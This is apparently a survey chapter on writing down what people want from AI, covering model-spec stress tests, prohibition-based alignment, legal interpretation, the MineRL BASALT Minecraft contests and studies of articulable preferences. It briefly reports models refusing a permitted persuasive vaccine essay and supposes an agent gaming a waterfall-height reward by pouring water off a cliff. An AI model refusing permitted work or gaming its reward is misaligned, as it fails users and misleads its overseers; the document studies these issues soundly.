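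Some failures came from conflicting principles. The Model Spec included principles to assume that users have good intentions and to avoid enabling harm. If a request could come from a researcher or from someone dangerous, helping may enable harm, while refusing may mean failing to assume good intentions. Other failures came from ambiguous wording. When asked about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, one model emphasized fairness and another emphasized the market. The judges decided that both had broken the rule to take an objective point of view, but it is unclear what an objective answer would have been.

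The judges also had trouble applying the document consistently. Any two of them agreed on 68 to 77% of answers, compared with a little over half expected by chance. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science course without evolution or climate change, and the answer left them out but contained nothing false. One judge accepted it, while another thought the omission broke the rule about factual accuracy. Zhang and colleagues attribute most disagreements to different readings of the principles rather than carelessness. No judge was always the strictest, so adjusting for one judge's severity would not fix the problem.

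These rates come from requests designed to be difficult, so they are a poor guide to ordinary conversations. A model can also fail because it was trained poorly, even if the document is clear. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the Model Spec required them to present any side of a debate and included a similar example about a tobacco company. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a tension between principles, but the models could equally have learned something in training that outweighed the text.

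### Prohibitions and ideals

In *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, Cheng (2026) argues that people can write down what they reject far more completely than what they want. The right detail, length and tone for an answer depend on what the reader knows, so no finite set of rules will define a good answer. But a checker can tell whether an answer breaks a ban on inventing citations without knowing anything about the reader. Each new prohibition also removes some possible answers and never brings any back. Cheng concludes that with enough prohibitions, almost any remaining answer will be acceptable.

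He uses this to explain some surprising results. In a 2025 experiment, researchers penalised a model for wrong solutions to maths problems and never rewarded it for right ones. It did as well as models trained by standard methods that use both penalties and rewards. The model could already produce plausible solutions, so making the wrong ones less likely made the right ones more likely.

But if this explanation is right, most of the success comes from what the model learned earlier. Prohibiting bad answers leaves good ones only if the model was already likely to produce some. An empty reply would invent no citations, reveal no secrets and contradict no facts. Similarly, someone could follow a list of things never to say to a woman whose father has just died and still not comfort her.

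In one such case from the stress test, a user in danger asked how to build tools for self-defence. All the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun from household items, and some also suggested other ways to stay safe. The judges passed all the answers because the prohibition did not distinguish helpful refusals from useless ones.

Prohibitions also need more interpretation than Cheng allows. Two food inspectors in the same kitchen often found different violations. Two of the AI judges disagreed about whether a made-up example of how a bank assesses loans counted as financial advice without a proper disclaimer. Whether something is private or dangerous can depend on who is asking and why, as the right tone does.

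Cheng accepts that helpfulness, creativity and tone may be impossible to define by prohibitions. He suggests using prohibitions for safety, factual accuracy and logical consistency, and comparisons for the rest. This narrower proposal is more convincing, at least where a program or a competent person can check for violations. Anthropic's approach is roughly similar. It sets a few absolute prohibitions and leaves much else to judgment, which it guides with explained values as well as comparisons.

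### Reading rules as judges do

Courts have long had to decide cases that written rules don't settle. The legal scholar Nicholas Caputo argues in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2025) that deciding how judges should apply the law and getting a model to act on human values are problems with the same structure. A judge begins with the written law, looks at how earlier courts applied it, and extends the pattern to the new case. If several extensions fit the earlier decisions equally well, she has to choose between them on grounds such as justice or policy. She gives her reasons, which later judges can use.

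One of Caputo's examples is the English case *McLoughlin v O'Brian*, which the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed. A woman was at home when her family had a car crash, and she suffered severe shock after seeing them in hospital. Courts had previously compensated people who saw an accident or came upon it soon afterwards. A court could read those decisions as requiring a claimant to be at the scene, or as making a careless driver pay for any shock he could have foreseen. Both rules fitted the precedents, just as two ways of continuing the series fitted everything Wittgenstein's pupil had written.

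Caputo compares Constitutional AI with Dworkin's theory, in which judges interpret the law through the principles that best justify it. He compares training on decided cases with Cass Sunstein's account, in which judges reason by analogy and can agree about a case without sharing a theory. A precedent can serve as a rule or as an example, since the ruling states a rule and the facts show one application of it. Anthropic asks Claude to interpret its constitution by something close to Dworkin's method. Where the text is unclear, Claude should choose the reading that makes the whole document most coherent, given its wording, Anthropic's explanations and Anthropic's views on particular cases.

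The comparison describes well what any reader of an incomplete rule has to do, but different readers may still reach different answers. Ho notes that immigration judges in New York grant asylum at rates ranging from 6% to 91%, even when cases are assigned without regard to their merits. Legal systems try to limit such differences with appeals and with precedents that bind even judges who disagree with them.

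Developers could likewise collect the cases on which their AI judges disagree, settle them and add the decisions to the document with reasons. Zhang and colleagues recommend a similar use of disagreements, to find principles that need a clearer definition or more examples. The Seattle health department did something similar with its inspectors. In the 1960s, federal judges in Detroit, Chicago and Brooklyn met once a week to discuss sentences, and one judge reported that the meetings affected about a third of the decisions.

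The legal comparison is weakest on authority. Judges usually interpret laws that somebody else made, and a legislature that dislikes the result can often change the law, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI write their own documents and also decide what those documents mean in hard cases.

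## Minecraft tasks attempted through all three channels

Most of the experiments so far tested one kind of teaching at a time, each on its own task. Two competitions, held in 2021 and 2022 under the name MineRL BASALT, set the same four tasks to dozens of teams and let them teach their agents however they liked. The tasks take place in Minecraft, a video game in which players explore a world made of blocks, gather materials and build things. Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021), in *NeurIPS 2021 Competition proposal*, describe them:

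- Find a cave.
- Make a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it.
- Build a pen beside a village house and get two animals of the same kind into it.
- Build a new house in the style of the village, without damaging the village.

For each task, teams received a short description and recordings of people doing it, but no reward function. Judges who had read the same description then watched videos of two agents attempting the task and chose the better attempt or called a draw. A rating system like the one used in chess turned these choices into scores. The descriptions were for the teams and the judges, so a programmer had to turn a written rule into code before it could reach an agent.

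### Scenic waterfalls and unharmed villages

A program could easily check whether an agent has emptied its bucket, but not whether the waterfall is beautiful or the picture scenic. If a programmer rewarded the height of the waterfall, an agent could pour the water off the nearest cliff and take the picture while facing a rock.

The village raises a different problem, because harm to it is hard to define in a written rule. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the 2022 instructions, which give examples of harm such as taking animals from existing pens, damaging houses or farms, and attacking villagers. But a builder may have to level the ground, and may break blocks they have misplaced. A rule against changing anything in the village would make the job impossible, while a list of forbidden acts would probably miss something,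 such as walling up a neighbour's front door.

The new house had to match the village's style, but the organisers were more interested in slight deviations than in exact copies. A program that measured similarity would give an exact copy the highest score. A house fits in if the people looking at it accept it, like the acceptable loaf in Collins's bakery. The organisers also barred teams from extracting extra information from the game, so an agent had to use the picture on its screen even to tell whether it was in a village.

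### The clone that visited waterfalls

The organisers provided a behavior-cloning agent as a baseline. In 2021, it learned to go near waterfalls but rarely made one. Shah and colleagues presume that it went there to take pictures, as the people in the recordings had done, and that it seldom poured water because pouring made up a tiny fraction of the recorded actions.

*BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reports that the average waterfall recording from 2022 lasts 84 seconds, with 20 actions a second, or 1,680 actions in all. If pouring the water takes one of those actions, a clone that never pours makes only one mistake in 1,680 but still fails the task. The clone that braked when the dashboard light was on also scored well despite a serious fault.

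Two teams, obsidian and voggite, found partial remedies. In 2021, obsidian gave its agent a memory, and the agent learned to stay near its new waterfall and end the task there instead of wandering off. In 2022, voggite gave rare actions more weight in training and specified by hand that the agent should change its behavior after pouring the water, because it then needs to climb down and take the picture. Voggite's agent scored 0.43 on the waterfall task, compared with −0.23 for that year's cloning baseline.

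### A reward model that passed its test

The table shows the scores of the three best entries of 2021 and the baseline, taken from *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022). A score of zero is the average for the group.

| Entry | Submitted agent | Cave | Waterfall | Pen | House | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
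| KAIROS | Scripts, an image classifier and cloned walking | −0.23 | 2.81 | 0.15 | −0.06 | 0.67 |
| obsidian | Demonstrations, with practice in the game | 1.07 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.61 |
| NotYourRL | Demonstrations | 0.44 | 0.13 | 1.59 | 0.03 | 0.55 |
| Baseline | Demonstrations | −0.26 | −0.43 | −0.04 | −0.12 | −0.21 |

KAIROS trained its classifier on about 82,000 images that people had labeled as showing features such as caves, mountains and water. A program used the classifier's output to switch between walking, which the agent had learned from demonstrations, and routines the team had written. KAIROS came first because of its score on the waterfall task. On the other three tasks it averaged −0.05, about the same as a typical entry.

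NotYourRL had planned to use comparisons as well. It followed a method Ibarz and colleagues developed in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, which first trains an agent on demonstrations and then improves it with a reward model learned from comparisons. The team ran short of time, so it had a program label the clips by three rules: clips of a person always ranked above clips of the agent, clips of the agent always ranked above clips of random play, and later clips ranked above earlier ones from the same attempt.

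The reward model predicted the preferred clip more than 80% of the time on all four tasks, but training on its rewards did not visibly improve the agent, so the team submitted the agent it had trained on demonstrations alone. The reward model could have learned to predict these labels without learning what the waterfall task required, perhaps from how smoothly the view moves when a person is playing. Shah and colleagues also suspect that the labels contained too little information about the task. They expect real human judgments to work better, but none of the top teams in 2021 collected any during training.

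Automatic labels can help somewhat on a narrower task. *DIP-RL* (Novoseller, Goecks and colleagues, 2023) used 25 human demonstrations of chopping trees and labelled comparisons automatically, always preferring the person's clip to the agent's. In its best attempt, the agent collected four logs, the most possible. On average, it collected about 2.5 times as many logs as an agent trained on the true number of logs without demonstrations. But a simpler method, which gives each demonstrated step a reward of 1 and each of the agent's own steps a reward of 0, did 13.8% better on average. The comparisons therefore added little, though each method had only one training run.

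### Scripts win again

In 2022, teams could start from a large model that OpenAI had trained on videos of people playing Minecraft, so most agents could already find their way around. The scores below come from Milani and colleagues' report on the contest.

| Entry | Main method | Cave | Waterfall | Pen | House | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human expert | | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.43 |
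| First human expert | | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| GoUp | Scripts, detectors and cloned walking | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| UniTeam | Copying from the most similar demonstration | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Baseline | Cloning | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
| KAIROS | Demonstrations and comparisons | −0.35 | −0.32 | −0.41 | −0.36 | −0.36 |
| KABasalt | Demonstrations and comparisons | −0.57 | −0.23 | −0.41 | −0.31 | −0.38 |
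| Random actions | | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 | −1.35 |

The winning team, GoUp, noticed that in every task the agent walks around, finds a suitable place or target and then does the job. The team wrote code for what it could describe, including routines for building pillars, walls and doors. For what it could only recognise, it labelled about 25,000 images of caves, animals, flat ground and mountain tops, and trained detectors on them. This split was sensible because people can identify many caves without being able to define one for a computer.

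The judges also answered specific questions about each pair of videos. GoUp's agent made waterfalls at close to the human rate, but Milani and colleagues found that it did poorly on every other question about the task, including choice of location and picture quality. Its scripts specified how to make a waterfall, but not what would make it scenic. No learning agent beat the human experts on any question in any task.

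Milani and colleagues suggest using a random agent to check that judges' answers are sensible. The random agent should do badly on everything except avoiding harm, because it achieves nothing and so seldom damages a village.

### Why the contest doesn't rank the methods

KAIROS returned in 2022 with a new method in which the agent imitated demonstrations while a reward model learned from people's comparisons of its attempts. KABasalt also aimed to combine demonstrations and comparisons. Both finished below the cloning baseline, but by only 0.04 and 0.06, which is too little to mean much. KABasalt's main achievement was getting OpenAI's model to work with existing reinforcement learning software, and the team was still developing its method when the contest ended. Both teams won research prizes for their ideas. Their scores probably reflect the difficulty of the engineering more than how much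 comparisons can teach.

The contest also gave demonstrations an advantage. Teams received hundreds of hours of recordings, but when the organisers retrained the leading entries, they allowed at most ten hours of human feedback and four days on one graphics card for all four tasks. Split evenly, that is two and a half hours of feedback per task. The researchers who judged Hopper's backflips could compare about 2,250 pairs of clips in that time, but a clip lasting a second or two seldom shows whether a picture will be scenic. The contest's judges watched longer videos, answered several questions and explained their choices, which took more than five minutes per pair, so they would complete only 28 comparisons in the same time.

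The judges called a draw in 80% of comparisons in 2021. In 2022 the rate ranged from 28% to 44% across tasks and was highest for the pen and the house. The agents had improved, but the organisers had also replaced a small pool of contractors with online workers. Shah and colleagues accept that a second round of judging might have put the top three of 2021 in a different order. They also warn against comparing scores between years, because each score depends on which other agents took part.

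The gap between people's and machines' scores in 2022 is too large to be noise, and GoUp's lead over the other teams is also fairly convincing. But the teams differed in skill, resources and how much code they wrote by hand, so their scores can't show whether machines learn less from comparisons than from demonstrations.

### Demonstrations and comparisons in Atari games

Ibarz and colleagues ran a fairer test in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They trained the same kind of agent on nine games with demonstrations, comparisons or both. In most runs, a program made the comparisons using the game's score.

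Agents trained on both demonstrations and comparisons needed only about 1,000 comparisons to beat imitation alone in seven of the nine games. Demonstrations mattered most in games where an agent is unlikely to find the right moves by chance. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents that had only comparisons made no progress, because a judge can't reward good play that never happens. In Q*bert, an agent with demonstrations and 1,100 comparisons outperformed one with 6,800 comparisons alone. But demonstrations made agents worse at Enduro, where the human expert had played rather poorly.

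Some runs also used automatic labels that ranked the expert's clips above the agent's early ones, which was the first of NotYourRL's three rules. These labels helped in the three games that were hardest to explore but hurt in Breakout, where the human players had missed the best strategy. Ibarz and colleagues added the labels to comparisons of the agent's own attempts, whereas NotYourRL had only automatic labels. This may be why the labels helped Ibarz and colleagues but not NotYourRL.

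People were better judges than the program in only one game, Beamrider, and clearly worse in three. They tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, but the resulting rewards trapped agents in repetitive behaviour that made no progress. In Montezuma's Revenge, people also penalised the character's death, which the game's score does not.

Atari games are an easier test than Minecraft in one respect, because an agent that plays badly in Atari often dies or gets stuck, so the game itself reveals much of the goal. Shah and colleagues point out that even agents driven purely by curiosity, with no reward, tend to get high scores. In Minecraft, an agent given the waterfall task can ignore it and wander off without the game stopping it.

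### Six kinds of simulated feedback

Metz and colleagues compared more kinds of feedback under equal conditions in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*. They simulated each kind in ten tasks, most of them with walking robots or cars:

- a rating of an attempt from 1 to 10
- a comparison of two attempts
- a demonstration by an expert policy
- a correction, in which the expert policy improves on an attempt
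- a description, which gives a reward to a whole group of similar situations and actions
- a comparison of two such groups

Researchers trained reward models on 10,000 items of each kind of feedback, then trained agents on the learned rewards. Across the tasks, other kinds of feedback equalled or beat the usual method of comparing attempts. Descriptions and group comparisons generally worked best, though demonstrations did better with a swimming robot. Descriptions also held up better when the researchers added errors to the feedback.

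A description is the closest of the six to a written rule, but this result is limited evidence for rules because the program had the true reward function and could calculate the right number for each of 10,000 groups. A person who could do that would hardly need the other methods. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions would be difficult to collect from people. Giving each method the same number of items also doesn't give each the same amount of human time.

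As with NotYourRL, a reward model's test results predicted the agent's behaviour poorly. Rewards learned from demonstrations for a simulated humanoid matched the true rewards badly but still produced an agent almost as good as the expert. For a four-legged robot, the agent did worse than the expert even though the learned rewards matched the true ones closely. Averaging the rewards from all six kinds of feedback worked as well as the best single kind for one running robot, but no better than the average kind for a two-legged walker. Adding more kinds of feedback therefore doesn't reliably improve results, at least when they are combined by a method as simple as averaging.

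### Watching the task, then practising it

Later agents have used the Minecraft demonstrations more effectively. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to predict what an expert's screen would show next and another to work out which keys and mouse movements would produce that picture. The first model learns from 2,946 hours of Minecraft video and then from videos of people doing the task. The second starts untrained and learns by playing, and even when it fails to follow the prediction, it learns what its actions did.

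If the agent can't yet carry out a step, the first model keeps predicting that step while the agent tries slightly random actions. Eventually one of them works, and the agent learns from it. This should help with rare but essential actions such as pouring water, which the cloning baseline had largely ignored.

After five hours of play, the agent outperformed every method in the comparison that did not depend on hand-written heuristics. Ryu and colleagues describe it as the first to succeed at the waterfall task through learned behaviour alone, though Shah and colleagues report that obsidian's agent had also learned to place a waterfall and stay beside it. The new result is a success rate. In 2022, GoUp's agent already made waterfalls almost as reliably as people, but the judges still thought little of its pictures.

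## How much of a shared preference can be written down

The judges in the Minecraft contest could tell a scenic picture from a dull one, but the contest did not measure how much of that judgment written criteria would have captured. Spangher and colleagues measured this for texts with CreativePreferences, their dataset of 317 million human judgments on 2.8 million texts in seven fields: coding, mathematics, law and policy, academia, journalism, fiction and humour.

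Nobody made these judgments for a study. Some are gatekeepers' decisions, such as a conference's rejection of a paper. Others are experts' picks from a pool, such as prizes or places on a newspaper's homepage. The rest are community votes, including upvotes and citations. Only about 16 million exist as individual records, and the others come from totals, such as the number of upvotes a joke received.

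### Three predictors of one vote

For each task, Spangher and colleagues built three predictors of the outcome. The simplest uses only programs, which check things like whether a code change makes a failing test pass. The second adds written criteria. A language model scores each text on criteria such as whether a story's rhythm holds when read aloud, and another model learns from past outcomes how much weight to give each score. The full model is a language model trained directly on the texts and outcomes, so it can use patterns that the criteria don't cover.

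The verifiability gap is how much adding written criteria to the programs improves prediction. The articulability gap is how much using the full model improves it further.

This test favors written criteria because the weights come from the data. People who write instructions without thousands of past outcomes have to guess the weights, as the builders of the soybean system did.

The performance measure is AUC (area under the curve). Given a random story that readers upvoted a lot and a random one that they didn't, the AUC is the probability that a predictor gives the popular story the higher score. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect predictor gives 1.

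For stories on the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, the programs reach 0.609, the programs and criteria together 0.665, and the full model 0.792. To find how much of the predictable preference the criteria account for, we compare improvements over chance:

(0.665 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5) ≈ 0.57

About 57% of what the full model can predict is articulable, and the other 43% is the articulability gap. The programs alone account for 37%. The full model doesn't capture everything readers have in common, and a better one would lower both the 57% and the 37%. The table gives one example from each field.

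| Outcome to predict | Programs | Programs and criteria | Full model | Articulable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asker accepts a coding answer | 0.639 | 0.733 | 0.764 | 88% |
| Votes for a maths answer | 0.575 | 0.640 | 0.688 | 74% |
| Agency responds to a public comment | 0.711 | 0.791 | 0.832 | 88% |
| Citations of a paper | 0.695 | 0.724 | 0.888 | 58% |
| News outlets pick up a press release | 0.653 | 0.749 | 0.774 | 91% |
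| Story upvotes | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 57% |
| Joke upvotes | 0.634 | 0.721 | 0.760 | 85% |

Across the 28 tasks that have a full model, the criteria typically account for at least 85% in coding, mathematics, law and journalism, but only about 61% in fiction and peer review.

Spangher and colleagues had expected humour to be one of the hardest fields to put into words, but criteria typically account for 85% there too, while programs account for only about 30%. One of the best criteria for jokes is misdirection followed by a reveal, which is hard to detect with a program but recognisable to a language model trained on many jokes. Another good criterion is how likely people are to share the joke, which a human reader might find difficult to judge. The percentages therefore reflect both the criteria and the model that applies them.

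### Larger crowds, larger gaps

The gap between what written criteria can predict and what the full model can predict is largest for community votes and smallest for experts' picks. In peer review, the criteria account for 64% of what the full model can predict about which papers a conference selects for a spotlight or talk, 61% for acceptance and 58% for citations. The gap tended to be larger when more people took part in a judgment (rank correlation 0.46).

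This fits Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge, which belongs to a group. But the correlation mostly reflects the difference between votes, verdicts and picks, and it leaves most of the variation between tasks unexplained. The study also found no clear link between the gap and whether the deciders were accountable, which gives little support to the idea that juries choose on grounds they can defend in public.

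A crowd can also contain several groups with different standards. When Spangher and colleagues fitted one set of weights to moderators' decisions in four Reddit communities, the criteria predicted which posts the moderators removed with an AUC of only 0.606. With separate weights for each community, the AUC ranged from 0.696 to 0.837. Much of the apparent gap came from disagreement between communities about which criteria matter, and each community's standard was fairly easy to state. Fitting separate weights did not close the gap in eight other tasks, including story upvotes.

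Two people also read texts on which the full model did much better than the criteria. They often noticed clear writing, a twist or novelty. These are easy to name but hard to explain to someone who can't already recognise them, and novelty also depends on what else people have written. For citations, how similar papers had fared predicted the outcome better than the whole list of criteria. Adding this information closed 46% of the gap, while the equivalent information for jokes closed none of it.

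### Missing criteria, weak judges and lucky timing

The gap might exist only because the criteria were poor. For story upvotes, increasing the number of criteria from 8 to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and the curve was levelling off at about 0.668.

To estimate how much further searching would add, Spangher and colleagues adapted a method ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet seen. Suppose the last round of searching raised the AUC by 0.004, and 40% of the criteria it proposed were new. The ratio of undiscovered to discovered criteria is then roughly 40 to 60, so the undiscovered ones should add at most about 0.004 × 40/60, or 0.003. This assumes that the most useful criteria are usually found early. In five tasks, including citations, the estimate was above 0.05, so further searching could still noticeably narrow those gaps. The study also had no experts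 in any of the fields write criteria; they all came from language models and a collection of published guidance.

Good criteria could also score poorly because a weak judge applies them badly. Replacing the judge with other language models changed the AUC by at most 0.031. Rewriting the instructions to suit each judge added at most 0.05, and it added that much only in peer review. The best result for paper acceptance was 0.694, well below the full model's 0.777.

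The most serious doubt is that the full model may be picking up cues unrelated to quality. Stories posted early in a thread have longer to collect votes, and timing alone predicts upvotes with an AUC of 0.829, better than any model that read the story. When both predictors could use timing, the gap between them fell from 0.097 to 0.037. When Spangher and colleagues compared only stories posted at similar points in a thread, the gap shrank by about 30%.

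They also removed the influence of 70 such cues statistically, which lowered the full model's AUC for stories from 0.792 to 0.737. By that figure, the criteria would account for about 70% of the predictable preference instead of 57%. In ten of the 13 tasks they tried this on, the full model fell to the level of the criteria or below. The correction removes too much, because it also takes out real quality that correlates with a cue, as when a story is better because it is longer. Still, the evidence for a gap is much stronger for stories and citations than for most other tasks.

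In another experiment, a language model described each story in 60 words without seeing how many votes it got. A predictor trained on these descriptions recovered 77% of the advantage that a predictor trained on the full stories had over the criteria. In a smaller test, removing all praise and criticism from the descriptions made almost no difference. So words can convey most of what matters about a particular story. It seems harder to write down in advance what makes stories good, which the predictor still had to learn from the votes.

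Spangher and colleagues do not call the gap tacit knowledge, because they have ruled out or limited several other explanations but not all of them. The outcomes are also votes and editorial choices, not moral judgments, so we can learn little from readers' taste in horror stories about how much of a shared sense of kindness people could write down.

### Choosing by the written criteria

The gap affects which text ranks first. In 13 of 16 tasks where people had chosen from a group of texts, the full model ranked their choice first more often than the criteria did. When the two picked different papers as the most cited, the full model was right 4.4 times as often as the criteria, and for stories it was right 1.5 times as often.

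Spangher and colleagues then had language models write new texts, added human ones, and ranked them all with both predictors. On average, the full model's top-ranked text came at about the 70th percentile when ranked by the criteria, while the top-ranked text by the criteria came only at about the 60th percentile in the full model's ranking. Selecting by the written criteria therefore lost more of the unstated preference than selecting by the full model lost of the stated one.

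For a prompt about a necromancer, the criteria ranked first a scene between a master and an apprentice that was half dialogue, with plenty of escalation and a payoff. The full model ranked first a quiet first-person account with no dialogue. Each predictor ranked the other's top choice around tenth of 22.

Some asymmetry is expected, because the full model can detect most of what the criteria measure and has also learned much that they leave out. No people judged the new stories, so both predictors could be wrong about them. Spangher and colleagues also did not train a writer on either score, so we don't know whether its stories would come to resemble the necromancer's apprentice.

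### Working back from choices to principles

Constitutional AI starts with written principles and uses them to produce comparisons. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) tries to recover principles from comparisons. A language model looks at each pair of answers and the choice someone made, then proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". The software groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. The language model then applies each remaining principle to the pairs, and the software keeps those that most often give the recorded choice. Finally, a language model uses the finished list to try to reproduce choices it has not seen.

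On ordinary human comparisons of chatbot answers, the list of principles hardly changed the results, because the language model already made most of the same choices without it. Findeis and colleagues therefore reversed all the human choices. GPT-4o matched the reversed choices 27% of the time without principles and 66% of the time with principles recovered from 65 reversed pairs. In a larger test, the figures were 34% and 61%. The older GPT-3.5 did no better than chance with the same principles. A short list can thus convey preferences that differ from a model's default choices, but the model has to be capable enough to follow it.

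In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) looked for the ways answers differed before asking which of those differences people liked. They used a sparse autoencoder to find 32 recurring differences in each of seven datasets, and a language model described each one in words, such as "uses emojis". Listing the differences also shows which preferences a dataset can't reveal. If the two answers in every pair are equally polite, no number of comparisons will show whether people care about politeness.

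Each pair had about four of these differences on average. Predictions based on them had an AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model, so the differences captured about two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over chance. This probably overstates how much the descriptions express, because the predictions used the numerical strength of each difference, which a short phrase conveys only roughly. In one dataset where annotators had explained their choices, at least one of the differences present matched the explanation 60.4% of the time, compared with 33.3% for differences picked at random from those absent.

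A list of principles still doesn't include a way to combine them. Suppose the principles for replying to the bereaved woman are to ask about her father, keep the reply short and include practical information. One reply asks about her father. The other is shorter and gives a counsellor's number. The second reply does better on two of the three principles, but someone who thinks that asking about her father matters most would choose the first.

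In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of applying the same recovered principles, using three datasets and six language models. They either gave a language model the whole list or took a majority vote among the principles. The two methods chose the same answer only 73% of the time. Giving a model the whole list matched people's choices 64.5% of the time, compared with 60.7% for the majority vote.

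They then discarded weak principles and rewrote others after seeing where those principles failed. The two methods now agreed with each other 78% of the time and matched people's choices 65.5% and 64.6% of the time. This suggests that the language model's own preferences had been compensating for poor principles. For comparison, Anthropic's labelers and researchers agreed with each other no more than about 65% of the time.

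Better wording did less to make different models interpret a principle in the same way. When two models agreed that a principle applied, they agreed on which answer it favoured 72% of the time with the original wording and 73% after the rewriting. A single model asked twice made the same choice about 81% of the time. What a principle means in practice depends partly on who applies it, as with food inspectors and model specifications.

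### What a readable preference is good for

People can object to a preference once they can read it. On the website LMArena, visitors compare answers from two chatbots. Movva and colleagues found that refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and that visitors often preferred an unsafe answer to a justified refusal. A reward model trained on these choices picked the right answer in only 8.9% of safety tests, where guessing would have scored 25%. After the researchers reversed the 1,000 choices that showed this preference most strongly, the figure rose to 46.2%, with no clear loss on other tests.

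The original reward model was better at predicting what visitors had chosen, but some of what it had learned was better discarded. The same is true of a story predictor that relies on posting time. When written criteria predict choices less accurately than such a model, developers need to find out what produced the model's extra accuracy before concluding that the criteria miss part of people's taste.

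A readable description can also mislead. In another dataset, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 points. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. Indifference to the environment is a less likely explanation, since three-quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model could easily learn to penalize the subject even where it matters. The description was useful because the researchers could use it to decide which examples to read.

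Named preferences also let developers adapt a model in some respects but not others. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of annotators in that dataset prefer paragraphs to bulleted lists, although most annotators strongly prefer lists. Developers could give such users paragraphs without also tailoring answers to their politics. Adjusting for this preference improved predictions only slightly, by up to 1.1 points of AUC.

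In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) let people correct a model's conclusions about them. A language model first listed reasons someone might have for choosing between films or between actions in a moral dilemma, then condensed them into ten named dimensions, such as emotional depth or privacy. About 450 people took part in each of two experiments, one on films and one on dilemmas, and each person made 20 choices.

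Basing predictions on the named dimensions instead of ten random ones improved accuracy by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. Ten unnamed dimensions chosen by a standard statistical method did about as well for films and slightly worse for dilemmas, so making the dimensions readable did not reduce accuracy.

After each choice, some participants also saw three guesses about what they cared about. When they could keep or delete each guess, accuracy rose by a further 4.5 points for dilemmas but did not improve for films. When they could instead adjust each guess on a five-level scale, accuracy rose by 2.3 points for dilemmas and 2.6 for films. These corrections helped most when the model had seen only a few choices.

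In every version, participants preferred the summary of their tastes that took their corrections into account, including the film version in which the corrections had not improved the predictions. People may recognise themselves in a description that is no more accurate than the one it replaced, so developers who invite corrections should still test whether the corrections help predict new choices.
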